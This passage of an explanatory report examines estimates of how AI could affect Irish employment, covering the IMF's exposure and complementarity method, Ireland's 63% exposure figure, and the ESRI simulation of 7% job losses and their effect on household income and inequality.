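The value of w sets how much complementarity protects workers, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Lowering w from 1 to 0.5 raises the barrister's score in the example from 4.3 to 5.4 and the salesperson's from 5.9 to 6.2, which halves the barrister's advantage. The researchers used 0.5 as an illustration and did not estimate w from data. Changing w does not move occupations between the four groups, because the groups depend only on how occupations rank. Barristers would therefore stay in the complemented group even if courts and clients no longer objected to automated lawyers.

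Whether AI assists or replaces workers in the longer run will depend partly on how far governments regulate it, according to *Occupational exposures, complementarity and the potential consequences of A.I* (Williamson, Coates and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the Irish government's study.

Responsibility also varies within an occupation. A partner in a law firm has the same θ as a trainee who searches the case law, though only the partner answers for the advice. Cazzaniga and colleagues list such differences among their caveats, and American research suggests that they matter. According to The Irish Times' *Ireland and younger workers ‘most exposed’ to AI impact on jobs* (2026), the Department of Finance cited a finding that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations has fallen by 16% relative to other workers since ChatGPT's release. Employment of more experienced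 workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The finding does not separate occupations by complementarity, so it does not test θ directly, but it suggests that experience protects workers in a way that a score for the whole occupation misses.

### Whether more productive workers earn more

Pay depends on what a worker produces, how many other people could produce it, and what customers will pay for it. Doorley and colleagues review studies of programming, writing, customer support and taxi driving in which AI raised the productivity of less skilled workers and narrowed the gap with their more skilled colleagues. This is good for novices but may be less good for experts, whose skill becomes less scarce.

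The customer support result also fits poorly with the four groups. Pizzinelli and colleagues give telephone customer service as an example of work so routine that software could follow the script, yet AI made the people doing this kind of work more productive. AI can therefore help workers in jobs with low complementarity, at least until the employer decides that the software can do the work alone.

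There is little direct evidence on pay. Doorley and colleagues cite a study of listed Chinese companies from 2014 to 2022, which found that AI raised ordinary employees' wages by making workers more productive and changing their jobs. Almost all of that period was before ChatGPT's release.

In their own simulation of Ireland, Doorley and colleagues assumed that people who keep their jobs get an average pay rise of 2.6%, a figure from Goldman Sachs economists' survey of earlier research. They gave larger rises to occupations with higher complementarity. If the average θ were 0.55, the barrister in the example would get 3.1% and the salesperson 1.9%. They distributed job losses according to C-AIOE, so the barrister also faces some risk of losing the job. This is more realistic than sorting people into winners and losers, because everyone in an exposed occupation has some chance of either outcome.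 In their central scenario, in which about 7% of jobs are lost, the pay rises don't make up for the lost earnings, and average household income falls.

In the IMF researchers' own model, which they fitted to the British economy, workers' gains are also conditional. The share of national income going to owners of capital rises by 5.5 percentage points in all three scenarios. Output grows by nearly 10% when complementarity is low. When complementarity is high, total income rises by a similar amount but wages become more unequal. In their slides, the researchers report higher income for all workers only in the third scenario, which combines high complementarity with a larger productivity boost and raises output by 16%.

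Pizzinelli and colleagues caution that people in a complemented occupation gain only if they have the skills to use AI. Workers without those skills may find fewer openings and lower pay, even while demand for their occupation grows.

### Whether employers will need as many workers

If AI lets each solicitor in a firm handle 25% more cases, the firm can do the same work with 20% fewer solicitors. It will keep them all only if clients bring 25% more cases, perhaps because the service has become cheaper. Green, in a chapter for the OECD, calls the reduced need for workers the displacement effect and the increased demand for their services the productivity effect, and concludes that theory alone cannot determine which is larger. A high θ makes it likely that a solicitor will handle the case, but has no bearing on how many solicitors the firm employs.

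Pizzinelli and colleagues mention several effects their snapshot leaves out, some of which could add jobs and others remove them. New technologies have historically created new tasks and new jobs. A manager with AI tools may be able to supervise more people, which would raise demand for those workers and possibly lower it for managers. Foreign firms may also bring work home and give it to AI there. This matters a good deal for Ireland, which has many American employers, because an Irish office could lose jobs without any Irish employer adopting AI.

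The evidence on hiring since 2025 fits the pessimistic half of the IMF's claim better than the optimistic half. The Department of Finance said in February 2026 that the most visible effects were among recent graduates in highly exposed occupations with low complementarity, as the method would predict. It added that employers had adjusted mainly by hiring fewer people rather than by displacing existing staff. Employment growth has also fallen below trend in call centres and office administration, according to a Goldman Sachs report described by The Irish Times (2025).

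The same report finds weak growth in marketing consulting and graphic design, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. Pizzinelli and colleagues gave fashion designers as their example of creative workers whom image-generating software would help, because their work is so unstructured. Much the same argument would apply to graphic designers. The Irish Times' *AI begins to bite* (2025) reports recruiters' surveys that attribute a slump in professional services hiring to AI, though recruiters can measure the slump more reliably than they can identify its cause.

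There is some evidence on the other side. PwC's *AI reshapes global labour market into two distinct paths, rewarding human skills* (2026) analysed 2.4 million entry-level jobs in the United States. Openings that ask for skills usually expected of senior staff, such as leadership and strategic decision-making, have grown by 35% since 2019, while other entry-level openings have shrunk by 10%. This is roughly what one would expect if AI raised demand for judgement and lowered it for routine work. But PwC sells advice on adopting AI, and the comparison starts three years before ChatGPT and spans the pandemic. Doorley and colleagues cite research showing that firms that adopt AI grow faster and pay more, but these firms also tend to be larger, so AI may not be the reason.

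*Right Brain, Left Brain, AI Brain*, by the Dais, a Canadian policy institute, comes closest to a direct test because it uses the IMF's own groups. It searched job postings for signs that AI was eroding middle-income jobs and found no clear evidence. A review by the European Training Foundation, an EU agency, calls the evidence on AI and jobs mixed, partly because researchers use such different methods (ETF, 2026). None of this work shows that AI has increased employers' demand for workers in the complemented occupations.

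## How exposed Ireland is, and why

Yan Sun gave reporters no Irish figure in May 2026, but the Irish departments of finance and enterprise had published one on 11 June 2024 in *Artificial Intelligence: Friend or Foe?*, a set of three reports. One of them, *A Review of How AI could impact Ireland's Labour Market* (Williamson, Gannon and colleagues, 2024), applied the IMF's method to the Irish workforce and estimated that 63% of employment was in highly exposed occupations. The IMF's average for advanced economies is 60%.

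### From American scores to Irish jobs

The exposure and complementarity scores describe American occupations, so the Irish economists matched them to the occupations in Irish data. Doorley and colleagues, who later reused the results, report that the study has scores for 323 occupations in the British SOC 2010 classification. The IMF's worldwide estimate used only 72 broad groups. Williamson and colleagues then split the occupations at the median, as the IMF researchers had, and counted the people in each half. The employment data date from 2021, according to *Irish Labour Market Faces High AI Exposure*, an article on the job-search site WhatJobs.

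The Irish results come from the Department of Finance's *Ministers McGrath and Burke publish ‘Artificial Intelligence: Friend or Foe’ reports* (2024) and are shown beside the averages that Cazzaniga and colleagues calculated for advanced economies.

| Share of all employment | Ireland | Advanced economies |
|---|---|---|
| Highly exposed | 63% | 60% |
| – AI likely to complement the worker | 33% | 27% |
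| – at risk of substitution | 30% | 33% |
| Less exposed | 37% | 40% |

More than 2.8 million people were in work in Ireland in the second quarter of 2026, according to Fox's *Number of people employed increased by 21,000 in Q2 2026* (2026). If the 2021 shares still hold, about 1.76 million of them are in highly exposed occupations, with roughly 920,000 in the complemented group and 840,000 in the at-risk group. The at-risk group consists of 72 occupations, according to Silicon Republic's *Jury still out on benefits versus costs of AI* (2024). These make up 22% of the 323 occupations but employ 30% of workers, so they are larger than average.

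The 33% and 30% are shares of all employment. In *The Future of Work*, a talk to trade unionists, Wilson (2024) misquoted them as shares of the highly exposed jobs, which would leave more than a third of those jobs in neither group. The correct shares of highly exposed jobs are 52% and 48%.

### Who does the exposed work

The widest gap in the results is between women and men. According to Wilson, an economist at the Nevin Economic Research Institute, 76% of women and 51% of men work in highly exposed occupations. Many women work in administration and customer service, where exposure is high and complementarity is low, while men hold most of the jobs in farming and construction. The IMF researchers also found greater exposure among women in the other countries they studied. The 25-point gap is about eight times the gap between Ireland and the average advanced economy, but it isn't visible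 in a warning about Irish workers as a whole.

The two most exposed sectors are finance and insurance, and information and communication. In information and communication, 94% of people work in highly exposed occupations, most of them with low complementarity, according to *How AI is transforming the Irish Labour Market* (Smyth, 2025), a note for the expert group that advises the government on skills. Agriculture, forestry and fishing is the least exposed sector.

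Exposure varies by region because the industries differ. In Dublin, 71% of workers are in highly exposed occupations, the highest share of any region. Silicon Republic also lists Cork and Galway city among the more exposed places, and Cavan, Monaghan and Tipperary, which have larger farming industries, among the less exposed. If Dublin has about 30% of the country's workers, the share in the rest of Ireland is about 60%, the same as the average for advanced economies. This comparison is slightly unfair, because that average includes other countries' capitals, which also have many office workers.

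Williamson and colleagues found in the journal version of the study that exposure also rises with education, as does complementarity. AI can therefore affect more of graduates' work, but graduates are also better protected against losing it. Younger Irish workers are more exposed than older ones. *Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market* (Goodger, Valetto and Kuiper, 2026), which compares EU countries, finds that exposure peaks at ages 25 to 44. The two findings are compatible if "younger" includes people in their thirties.

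The results on earnings are harder to interpret. The Department of Finance found a positive correlation between exposure and pay, and took it to suggest that higher earners stand to benefit most from AI. That inference holds only if complementarity also rises with income. Goodger and colleagues find that it does across the EU, where exposure and complementarity both rise sharply from the eighth income decile upwards. Doorley and colleagues found a much weaker pattern among Irish households. Jobs with very high complementarity are more common at the very top and jobs with very low complementarity at the very bottom, but there is no clear trend in between. They also found more workers with a high C-AIOE, the score meant to indicate a risk of replacement, in richer households, partly because poorer households have fewer workers. Still, it seems safer to say that well-off Irish households have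 more at stake than to say that they will benefit most.

### How much the job mix explains

Like the IMF team, the finance department attributes Ireland's exposure to its high concentration of knowledge-intensive work, according to GMA Network's *AI adoption already hitting Irish graduate jobs, Ireland’s finance agency says*. This explains the extra exposure only if such work is more exposed than the rest of the economy and Ireland has more of it than other rich countries.

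The 94% figure establishes the first point for technology, and there is some evidence for the second. ICT specialists across all industries made up 6.3% of Irish employment in 2024, compared with 5.0% in the EU. Smyth ranks Ireland fifth on this measure.

It is possible to estimate how much difference this makes. The information and communication sector employed 180,600 people in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Unemployment rate hits four-year high in latest CSO Labour Force Survey* (2025), or about 6.5% of the total. (The statistics office, the CSO (2026), adopted a new classification of industries at the start of 2026, so later figures may not be comparable.) Combining that share with the study's exposure rates gives this:

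| | Share of jobs | Highly exposed | Contribution to national figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 6.5% | 94% | 6.1 points |
| All other sectors | 93.5% | 60.9% | 56.9 points |
| Ireland | 100% | 63% | 63 points |

The other sectors must average 60.9% for the total to be 63%. This estimate is only a rough guide because it combines exposure rates from 2021 with employment from 2025.

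Without this sector, Ireland's figure would be about 61%. Halving the sector is a fairer test than removing it, because every rich country has some technology workers. If the other sectors grew in proportion to fill the gap, the national figure would be 3.2% × 94% plus 96.8% × 60.9%, or about 62%.

Ireland's job mix helps explain its higher exposure, but ICT matters less than its frequent mention suggests. Moving one percentage point of employment from other sectors into ICT raises national exposure by only about a third of a point, because the other sectors are already 61% exposed. To explain the whole three-point gap, ICT's share of employment would have to be about nine points higher in Ireland than in the average advanced economy, which is more than the sector's entire share of Irish employment. Ireland's lead over the EU in ICT specialists adds less than half a point to national exposure.

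If the gap is real, most of it must come from elsewhere, presumably from finance, professional services and the many managers and professionals across the economy. This would fit the pattern Pizzinelli and colleagues found between rich and emerging economies. It would also explain why some countries without Ireland's cluster of American technology firms are at least as exposed. Goodger and colleagues put about two-thirds of workers in Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Denmark in highly exposed jobs.

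Changes in the mix of jobs can also shift a country's exposure quite quickly. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), which uses British survey data and a newer index, finds that the average worker moved up the exposure ranking by 4.5 percentile points between 2017 and 2023–24. Growth in occupations that were already highly exposed accounted for 99.6% of the rise. For the same reason, Ireland's measured exposure would fall if AI put programmers out of work and they took jobs on building sites, making the country look safer after the harm had already occurred.

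### Whether three points mean anything

Three per cent of Irish employment is about 84,000 people. Nursing and shop work each employ tens of thousands, so an error in matching one or two large occupations near the median could create or remove a gap of this size.

Such errors are quite likely. When Doorley and colleagues converted the study's 323 occupations into the international classification, some matched more than one international occupation. They split the workers evenly between the matches and warned that this might introduce "non-trivial measurement error". Their conversion came after the 63% estimate and did not affect it, but anyone who applies American scores to Irish jobs faces the same kind of problem.

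The Irish and international figures also rely on occupational classifications with different levels of detail. If a broad group of 100,000 Irish workers had average exposure just above the median, the IMF's method would count all 100,000 as highly exposed. A finer classification might place 40,000 of them in occupations below the median, which would lower the national figure by 1.4 percentage points. Other groups would produce errors in the opposite direction, but there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel exactly. Exposure can vary widely within real groups. Doorley and colleagues give construction supervisors a C-AIOE of 3.5 and financial accounts managers 5.5, although both belong to the same major group, one of nine. The median of 323 narrow occupations may also differ from the median of 72 broad ones.

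Newer indices still depend on researchers' choices. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) compares an open index with the leading one from 2023, and finds that they differ mainly in how much weight they give to exposure that depends on software nobody has built yet. The new index gives a lower count of exposed workers than the older one when it uses the older one's weighting, but a higher count when only direct exposure is included. No data can settle which weighting is right, so there is little reason to attach much importance to a three-point difference between two teams' separate estimates.

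The 60% average also doesn't show that Ireland is more exposed than *most* advanced economies. It gives more weight to populous countries, so the United States and Japan count for far more than Denmark does, and a country can be above it but below many of its neighbours. Ireland's 63% is near the middle of the IMF researchers' range for individual advanced economies and below their figure for Britain.

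Goodger and colleagues at the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, provide a better test because they treated every country in much the same way. They applied the exposure and complementarity scores to 2024 survey data from the 26 EU members other than Hungary. Ireland is among the six most exposed. Three countries have exposure of about two-thirds, and Ireland, Belgium and Sweden are just behind them. Some of the countries well below Ireland, such as Romania, are not advanced economies by the IMF's definition, and the comparison leaves out Britain, America and Japan.

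Sun is therefore probably right that Ireland is more exposed than most advanced economies, though "definitely" was too strong. The written version, "many advanced economies", is easier to defend. The evidence does not support a precise three-point lead.

Irish officials have described the same 63% figure in increasingly strong terms. In June 2024 the Department of Finance called Ireland "marginally more exposed" than the advanced-economy average. The journal version of December 2025 changed this to "relatively more exposed". On 26 May 2026, the day after the IMF briefing, Hrynczuk showed a conference slides from his department that described Ireland's labour market as one of the most exposed in the world, which is reasonable given a world average of 40%.

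### A better or a worse split

The government's figures suggest that Ireland's mix of exposed jobs is better than the average for advanced economies. The share of employment in jobs that AI is expected to complement is six percentage points higher in Ireland, and the share in at-risk jobs is three points lower. Taken literally, this means all of Ireland's extra exposure is in jobs where AI is supposed to help workers.

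Managers and professionals have high exposure and generally high complementarity, so an economy with many of them should have many jobs that combine the two. Pizzinelli and colleagues found that differences in exposure between countries shrank once they accounted for complementarity.

But Goodger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They group Ireland with Luxembourg and the Netherlands as highly exposed countries where more of the exposed workers are likely to suffer than to benefit. They contrast these with Belgium, Denmark and Sweden, where more are likely to benefit. Their worst cases are Italy and Greece, where about a third of all workers are likely to suffer and 19% are likely to benefit.

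Differences in method probably account for much of the disagreement. Goodger and colleagues drew their dividing lines at the EU average, whereas the Irish study used the median occupation. A job with middling complementarity could easily fall on opposite sides of the two lines. Goodger and colleagues also had only 34 occupational groups for most countries, so many different jobs share a score. Timing may matter too. The Irish study used data from 2021, and Smyth reports that the number of ICT specialists in Ireland had grown by more than 50% since the pandemic, to 173,400 in 2024. If most of these jobs have low complementarity, as most jobs in the ICT sector do, their growth would have shifted the split towards jobs at risk.

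The government study is the better guide to Ireland on its own because it uses finer occupational categories. The think tank's study is better for comparing Ireland with other countries because it treats them consistently, though its occupational groups are crude. Since the two disagree, there isn't a good case for telling Irish workers that they are better protected than workers elsewhere. Even within Ireland, 33% of jobs are classed as complemented by AI and 30% as at risk, a difference as small as the gap with the advanced economies and just as sensitive to where researchers set the cutoff.

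### "More than 40%" and the estimates since

Ireland's 63% is far above the world's 40%, and the doubts about a three-point gap don't apply to a difference that large. Even Irish men, at 51%, are well above the world figure. "More than 40%" is true of Ireland, as it is of nearly every rich country, but it understates the result of the IMF's own method by more than a third.

The estimate that AI could affect over 40% of Irish jobs depends on how exposure is measured. The International Labour Organization's index gives 34% for high-income countries, so the Irish figure on that index could well be below 40%.

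The Department of Finance cautioned that both scores behind the 63% figure are relative, and that the index leaves out robots and newer uses of AI, such as summarising documents and searching with language models. Leaving out the newer language tools probably matters less for the national total, because the jobs with the most reading and writing were mostly above the median already. Including robots could change the total more, since 37% of Irish workers are in jobs below the median and many of them work with their hands.

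The department was still using the 63% figure in May 2026, and researchers have mostly reused the study's scores. In July 2026, the Irish Times' *Clerical and high-tech workers most at risk from AI growth, study finds* reported that around 110,000 Irish jobs could be vulnerable to automation. That is about 4% of employment, compared with the 30% that the government study placed at risk of substitution. The two estimates name similar workers, since the government's at-risk group also includes clerical staff and much of the technology sector. But the government study counts jobs as at risk if they fall on the wrong side of two medians, which is a much easier condition to meet than being open to automation.

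## How many exposed jobs might be lost

Displacement means losing a current job because AI does the work, even if the worker later finds another. A call-centre worker who loses a job to a chatbot and starts a new one a month later counts as displaced. A solicitor who drafts contracts with AI for the next twenty years has an exposed job but is not displaced.

The main Irish estimate of displacement is about 7% of current jobs. It comes from a study by Doorley and colleagues for the Economic and Social Research Institute (ESRI), an independent research body, and the Department of Finance. They published it on 9 April 2026, about six weeks before the IMF's Dublin briefing.

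About 2.84 million people were in work in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Irish labour force nears 3m as employment continues to rise* (2026). Applied to that total, the percentages in the Irish debate give the following numbers of people.

| Share of employment | Workers | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | about 1.79 million | People in highly exposed occupations, on the government's 2024 estimate |
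| 40% | about 1.14 million | The number Ireland would have in such occupations if it matched the world average |
| 30% | about 850,000 | People in highly exposed occupations with low complementarity |
| 7% | about 200,000 | People who would lose their current job in the ESRI study's central scenario |

The top three rows count everyone in certain kinds of occupation, whether or not they lose their jobs. Only the last row counts people out of a job. Its total of 200,000 is a ninth of the exposed group and less than a quarter of the at-risk group, though some of those people would come from outside the at-risk group because Doorley and colleagues assigned losses to nearly every occupation.

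### How the study works

Doorley and colleagues took the C-AIOE scores (exposure, lowered for complementarity) that the 2024 government study gave Irish occupations. They averaged the scores within 39 broad occupational groups, giving more weight to occupations with more workers in the 2022 census. They then assigned each worker in the Survey of Income and Living Conditions, an official household survey, the average score for their group. Finer groups would have had too few survey respondents.

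The size of the shock is based on research from abroad. In the central scenario, the 7% of jobs lost and the 2.6% average pay rise for everyone else come from Goldman Sachs, and the 0.4 percentage point rise in the return on savings and investments comes from IMF researchers.

To share out the job losses, Doorley and colleagues shifted the scores so that the lowest-scoring group had zero, and made each group's losses proportional to its score. In simplified form:

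Group's loss rate = 7% × (group's score ÷ average score of all workers)

The average works out at about 1.48. ICT professionals score 2.90, so their loss rate is 7% × 2.90 ÷ 1.48, or 13.7%.

The last step used SWITCH, the ESRI's computer model of the Irish tax and welfare system. SWITCH applies the 2025 rules to each household in the survey to calculate its disposable income, meaning its income after taxes and benefits. The researchers randomly picked workers within each occupational group to lose their jobs and recalculated household incomes. They repeated this 50 times and averaged the results.

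The model assumes that the people selected to lose their jobs stay unemployed for more than nine months, find no other work, and use up the benefits they earned through social insurance. The results therefore describe Irish households about a year after the losses if the labour market has not adjusted at all.

### The occupations hit hardest

Clerical workers have the highest loss rates but would not account for most of the losses. The last column here multiplies the study's loss rates by its employment figures.

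| Occupational group | Workers | Loss rate | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General and keyboard clerks | 15,000 | 18.0% | 2,700 |
| Numerical and material recording clerks | 36,000 | 15.8% | 5,700 |
| Customer services clerks | 56,000 | 14.6% | 8,200 |
| ICT professionals | 65,000 | 13.7% | 8,900 |
| Business and administration associate professionals | 145,000 | 11.7% | 17,000 |
| Business and administration professionals | 155,000 | 11.4% | 17,700 |
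| Sales workers | 118,000 | 9.0% | 10,600 |
| Teaching professionals | 113,000 | 5.3% | 6,000 |
| Building workers (except electricians) | 74,000 | 0.6% | 400 |
| Health professionals | 103,000 | 0.0% | 0 |

The study's employment figures add up to only about 2.12 million workers, so the last column is better for comparing groups than for forecasting. Seven percent of that total is about 148,000 jobs. The two business and administration groups would together lose almost 35,000, nearly a quarter of those jobs. The Journal's *One in 14 Irish jobs could be taken by AI soon* led with keyboard clerks, but they would lose fewer than 3,000 jobs because there are so few of them left.

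Health professionals have zero estimated losses because the researchers shifted the scores to make the lowest one zero. Whichever group scored lowest would have lost no jobs, so the zero is not evidence that AI will displace no doctors or nurses. The shift also increases the relative differences between groups. Before it, keyboard clerks scored 5.67 and health professionals 3.73, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. If the researchers had made losses proportional to the original scores, keyboard clerks would have lost about 9% of their jobs and health professionals about 6%.

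There is little evidence for either version, because the scores are only relative. Doorley and colleagues checked their results against an index by Tolan and colleagues at the European Commission, which links 59 work tasks to 328 tests of AI through 14 mental abilities. They found a very similar pattern across income groups. This supports the broad ordering, with office workers at the top and building workers near the bottom, but the exact loss rates are less reliable.

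The model also gives a new recruit and a veteran in the same group the same chance of dismissal, though the researchers accept that young, inexperienced workers may be more likely to lose their jobs. They rely on young people being more often in entry-level occupations, which have their own scores. This partly addresses the problem, but it cannot capture a firm that keeps its senior accountants and stops recruiting trainees. A displacement estimate leaves out trainees who are never hired, because they have no job to lose.

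### Why richer households lose more and inequality still rises

In the central scenario, about 5% of people in each of the top two income deciles (tenths of the population ranked by household income) become unemployed, compared with less than 1% in the bottom two. Richer households have more workers, and more of those workers have a high C-AIOE. When Doorley and colleagues applied the same job-loss rate to every occupation, high-income households lost less, so C-AIOE scores account for part of the gap between income groups.

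Pay rises vary much less, from 2.2% to 2.8% across the deciles. Income before tax and benefits still falls in every decile, by an amount equal to about 1% of disposable income in the lowest and 6% in the second highest. Taxes and welfare absorb almost all the loss in the bottom two deciles and around half of it at the top, which leaves the second-highest decile with roughly 3% less to spend. The top decile does slightly better than the one below it because it owns most of the investments.

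Inequality rises in every scenario the researchers tried, even though the rich lose most on average, because each decile includes both people who lost their jobs and people who got a pay rise.

Suppose a country has ten households on €30,000 and ten on €90,000. One of the better-off households loses its job to AI and drops to €30,000, while AI raises the income of the other nine to €92,000. The average income of those ten households falls from €90,000 to €85,800, and the poorer ten lose nothing, so the gap between the two groups' averages narrows. But eleven households are now on €30,000 instead of ten, and the gap between them and the top earners has grown from €60,000 to €62,000.

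The Gini index measures inequality in households' new incomes, regardless of their previous incomes. It runs from 0, when every household has the same income, to 100, when one household has all of it. In the invented country, it rises from 25 to 26.5. In the Irish simulations, it rises by 0.3 to 1.2 points, which the researchers call moderate. *Will AI use in Irish firms lead to job losses*, an article on the Bank of Ireland-backed website ThinkBusiness, described this as "rapid increases in income inequality", but gave the milder description further down.

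The true rise could be somewhat larger than the simulated one because the household survey covers the richest 1% poorly and so probably misses a lot of investment income. The researchers also gave every investor the same extra return, starting from the 1% that Irish banks paid on long-term deposits in 2022, although someone with shares in technology companies might gain far more than someone with a savings account.

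### The range of scenarios

Doorley and colleagues acknowledged that the central scenario is uncertain and ran about 50 others, combining job losses of up to 10% with pay rises of up to 5%.

| | Most favourable case | Least favourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | No job losses, 5% pay rise | 10% job losses, no pay rise |
| Disposable income of the richest third | up 4% | down 6% |

Average household income is roughly unchanged when job losses and pay rises are both moderate and of similar size. The study shows roughly how large pay rises would have to be to keep average income from falling if a given number of jobs were lost and no new ones were created, so it does not show that AI will make Irish households poorer.

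The effect on the public finances varies even more, from a 14% gain in net revenue to a loss of nearly a quarter. Net revenue means income tax and social insurance contributions minus welfare payments, so the worst case is a loss of well under a quarter of all Irish tax revenue. The calculation leaves out VAT and corporation tax, a serious gap because Ireland depends so heavily on the profits of multinationals. If AI raised those profits, the state could collect more corporation tax even as its income tax receipts fell.

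### Where the 7% comes from

The 7% estimate is for the United States and comes from a Goldman Sachs research note by Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues, published in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. Doorley and colleagues cite the note under the names of two of its economists, Briggs and Kodnani.

For the note, the bank's economists used O*NET, the American database of occupations that the IMF's method also uses. They judged that AI could do 13 of its 39 types of work activity, up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty. Completing tax forms for a small business is level 4. Ruling on a complicated motion in court is level 6, so they assumed AI could not do it. They worked out what share of each occupation's tasks AI could take over, and assumed that it could not automate jobs done mainly outdoors or through physical labour.

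They then sorted jobs by that share:

- If AI could do at least half of the tasks, they assumed it would replace the worker. This covered 7% of American jobs.
- If it could do between 10% and 49%, they assumed it would assist the worker. This covered 63%, which has nothing to do with Ireland's 63%.
- The other 30% of jobs would see no effect.

The ESRI study's central scenario depends on the 50% cut-off that Hatzius and colleagues introduced. They wrote that they chose it "for illustration", and they considered their estimates too uncertain to include in the bank's main economic forecasts.

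The MIT economist Neil Thompson gives a reason to doubt any such cut-off. In Goldman Sachs' 2026 podcast *How will AI impact the labor market*, he says the effect on workers depends on which tasks machines take over, as well as how many. Satellite navigation took over the most expert part of a taxi driver's job, knowing the streets. Far more people could then do the work, so pay fell and the number of drivers grew. Spellcheckers took over the least expert part of proofreading, which left fewer proofreaders on better pay. An occupation could therefore lose more than half its tasks and still employ more people.

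In reply to the general objection, Doorley and colleagues say they had little choice. Firms began adopting AI only recently, survey data arrive late, and there are few unaffected workers to compare with, so hardly any research isolates AI's effect on employment. There is also some reason to think an American figure applies elsewhere, because the Goldman Sachs note estimates that AI could automate 25% of work in the United States and 24% in the euro area. Still, the Irish data determine only who loses a job in the simulation, not how many people do.

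The ESRI's central scenario appears to combine ten years of job losses with one year of productivity gains. The 7% job loss is the total over the whole transition, which the bank's note assumes takes ten years. Doorley and colleagues describe the 2.6% pay rise as an estimate of wage changes, but in the note it is the middle result of five studies of how much faster productivity grows each year at firms that adopt AI. Ten years at 2.6% would add up to about 29%. Pay would rise by less than that, since owners usually keep part of any gain and many firms would adopt AI late, but even the most generous ESRI scenario has pay rising by only 5%. This makes the finding that average household income falls weaker than the finding about who is most likely to lose a job.

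### Whether 7% is an upper bound

*AI & income inequality in Ireland* (Doorley, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026), the slides for the study's launch, labels the central scenario an "upper bound". According to the report, this is because the scenario's job losses and pay rise are both larger than those in other work the report cites.

That label was already slightly odd, because the study also simulates losses of 10%, and Goldman Sachs has since raised its own estimate. In August 2025 its economists expected AI to displace 6–7% of American workers, Harvey (2025) reported in *Goldman Sachs*. By July 2026 Briggs was predicting 9%, or 15 million people, according to the OECD's *Goldman Sachs Economist Warns AI May Displace 15 Million US Jobs* (2026). Nine percent of Irish employment would be about 256,000 people.

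The 9% comes from a different calculation, which Briggs explains in the podcast. He expects AI to raise productivity by 15% once firms have fully adopted it, and multiplies this by the rate at which past technologies displaced workers as productivity rose. This avoids the arbitrary 50% line, but assumes AI will displace workers at the same rate.

Daron Acemoglu, another MIT economist, says in the podcast that he expects smaller losses, of less than 2–4% within five years. He means net losses, after counting new jobs, whereas the 7% and 9% figures leave new jobs out. AI could displace 9% of a country's workers over a decade while total employment still grew, so his figure and Briggs's are closer than they look. Acemoglu expects larger net losses over 10 to 15 years if companies keep investing mainly in AI that replaces workers.

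### New jobs and timing

*Challenges and opportunities posed by artificial intelligence for income inequality*, ESRI's press release on its study, explains that the research could not account for jobs that AI might create. The researchers add that earlier technologies did not cause lasting unemployment, but they worry that AI is developing too quickly for the usual adjustment.

If history is a guide, estimates that leave out new jobs are too pessimistic. Briggs points out that American employers create about 30 million jobs a year and destroy about 29 million. If AI led them to create 5% more, that would add 1.5 million jobs a year, enough to absorb 15 million displaced workers over ten years. But the bank's 2023 note also cites research by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which found that technology displaced American workers and created new roles for them at about the same rate until around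 1980, and that displacement has been faster since.

The study leaves out some losses too. Displaced office workers would spend less, so shops and restaurants could cut staff. Doorley and colleagues say that such effects could displace more people with little education. It is unclear which omission matters more in the first year, but over a decade the omission of new jobs probably does.

The researchers give the timing only as the "short to medium term", which The Journal's headline changed to "soon". The Goldman Sachs note gives a more specific and less immediate timeline, because its ten years begin only when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI. Electric motors and personal computers reached that point about 20 years after they were invented, although the note suggests that AI could spread faster because it is so easy to use.

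The effect on Irish unemployment would depend heavily on how quickly the jobs were lost. The labour force reached 3 million in the third quarter of 2026, with unemployment at 5%, according to The Irish Times' *State's labour force reaches 'record high' of 3m people* (2026). That is about 150,000 people out of work. If another 200,000 lost their jobs at once and found no other work, as in the simulation, unemployment would rise to nearly 12%. Spread over ten years, the same losses would come to about 20,000 a year. Irish employment grew by 56,700 in the year to the end of 2025, according to the CSO's *Labour Force Survey Quarter 4 2025*, so a labour market growing at that rate could probably absorb them, though not necessarily in jobs that pay as well.

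A more hopeful Irish study, led by Taha Yasseri and commissioned by the industry training network Technology Ireland DIGITAL Skillnet, appeared in September 2026. Trinity College Dublin's *AI is reshaping workplace, not replacing jobs, new research finds* (2026) reports that AI was changing tasks and workflows more than it was eliminating jobs. The study covers workplaces today, so it does not contradict a forecast of displacement over the coming years, but it makes the sudden loss in the ESRI simulation look less likely.

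### The estimate of 110,000 jobs

*Engineering and AI*, a report from Engineers Ireland, the professional body for engineers, includes a figure of around 110,000 vulnerable jobs. The Irish Times covered the report on 3 July 2026. Most of it is about how AI is changing engineering.

Engineers Ireland's *73% of Irish adults worried about AI-led job losses*, which announces the report, gives the 110,000 figure on the condition that "domestic and international estimates" of AI's impact prove accurate. It does not name those estimates or explain how they produce the figure, and Engineers Ireland does not present the figure as the result of its own model or survey. The 73% in the title measures public opinion, not the number of jobs at risk.

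The domestic estimates may well include the ESRI study, published three months earlier, so the two may not be independent forecasts, even though they agree on which workers are most at risk. Engineers Ireland calls the evidence of productivity gains from AI in industry weak and cites American research in which nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity.

A loss of 110,000 jobs would be just under 4% of employment, which is a little over half of the ESRI study's central figure and well inside its range of scenarios. Based on that study's results, a pay rise of about 4% for everyone still in work would roughly offset the effect of these job losses on average household income, but the people who lost their jobs would still be much worse off.

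## What AI could do to Irish output and the movement of workers

The ESRI's 7% estimate leaves out any new jobs that people find after losing one. Reallocation is the movement of workers between sectors or occupations as AI changes demand for labour. It only partly overlaps with displacement. A clerk who loses a job at one bank and finds the same job at another is displaced but not reallocated. If banks hire fewer graduates and hotels hire more, workers reallocate even though nobody has lost a job.

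Khabbazan (2026), in *Ireland Selected Issues*, an IMF background paper for the 2026 review, estimated that AI could raise Irish output by 2.5% to 10.1% and move workers from some sectors to others. Khabbazan was on the team that visited Dublin in May.

### How the model works

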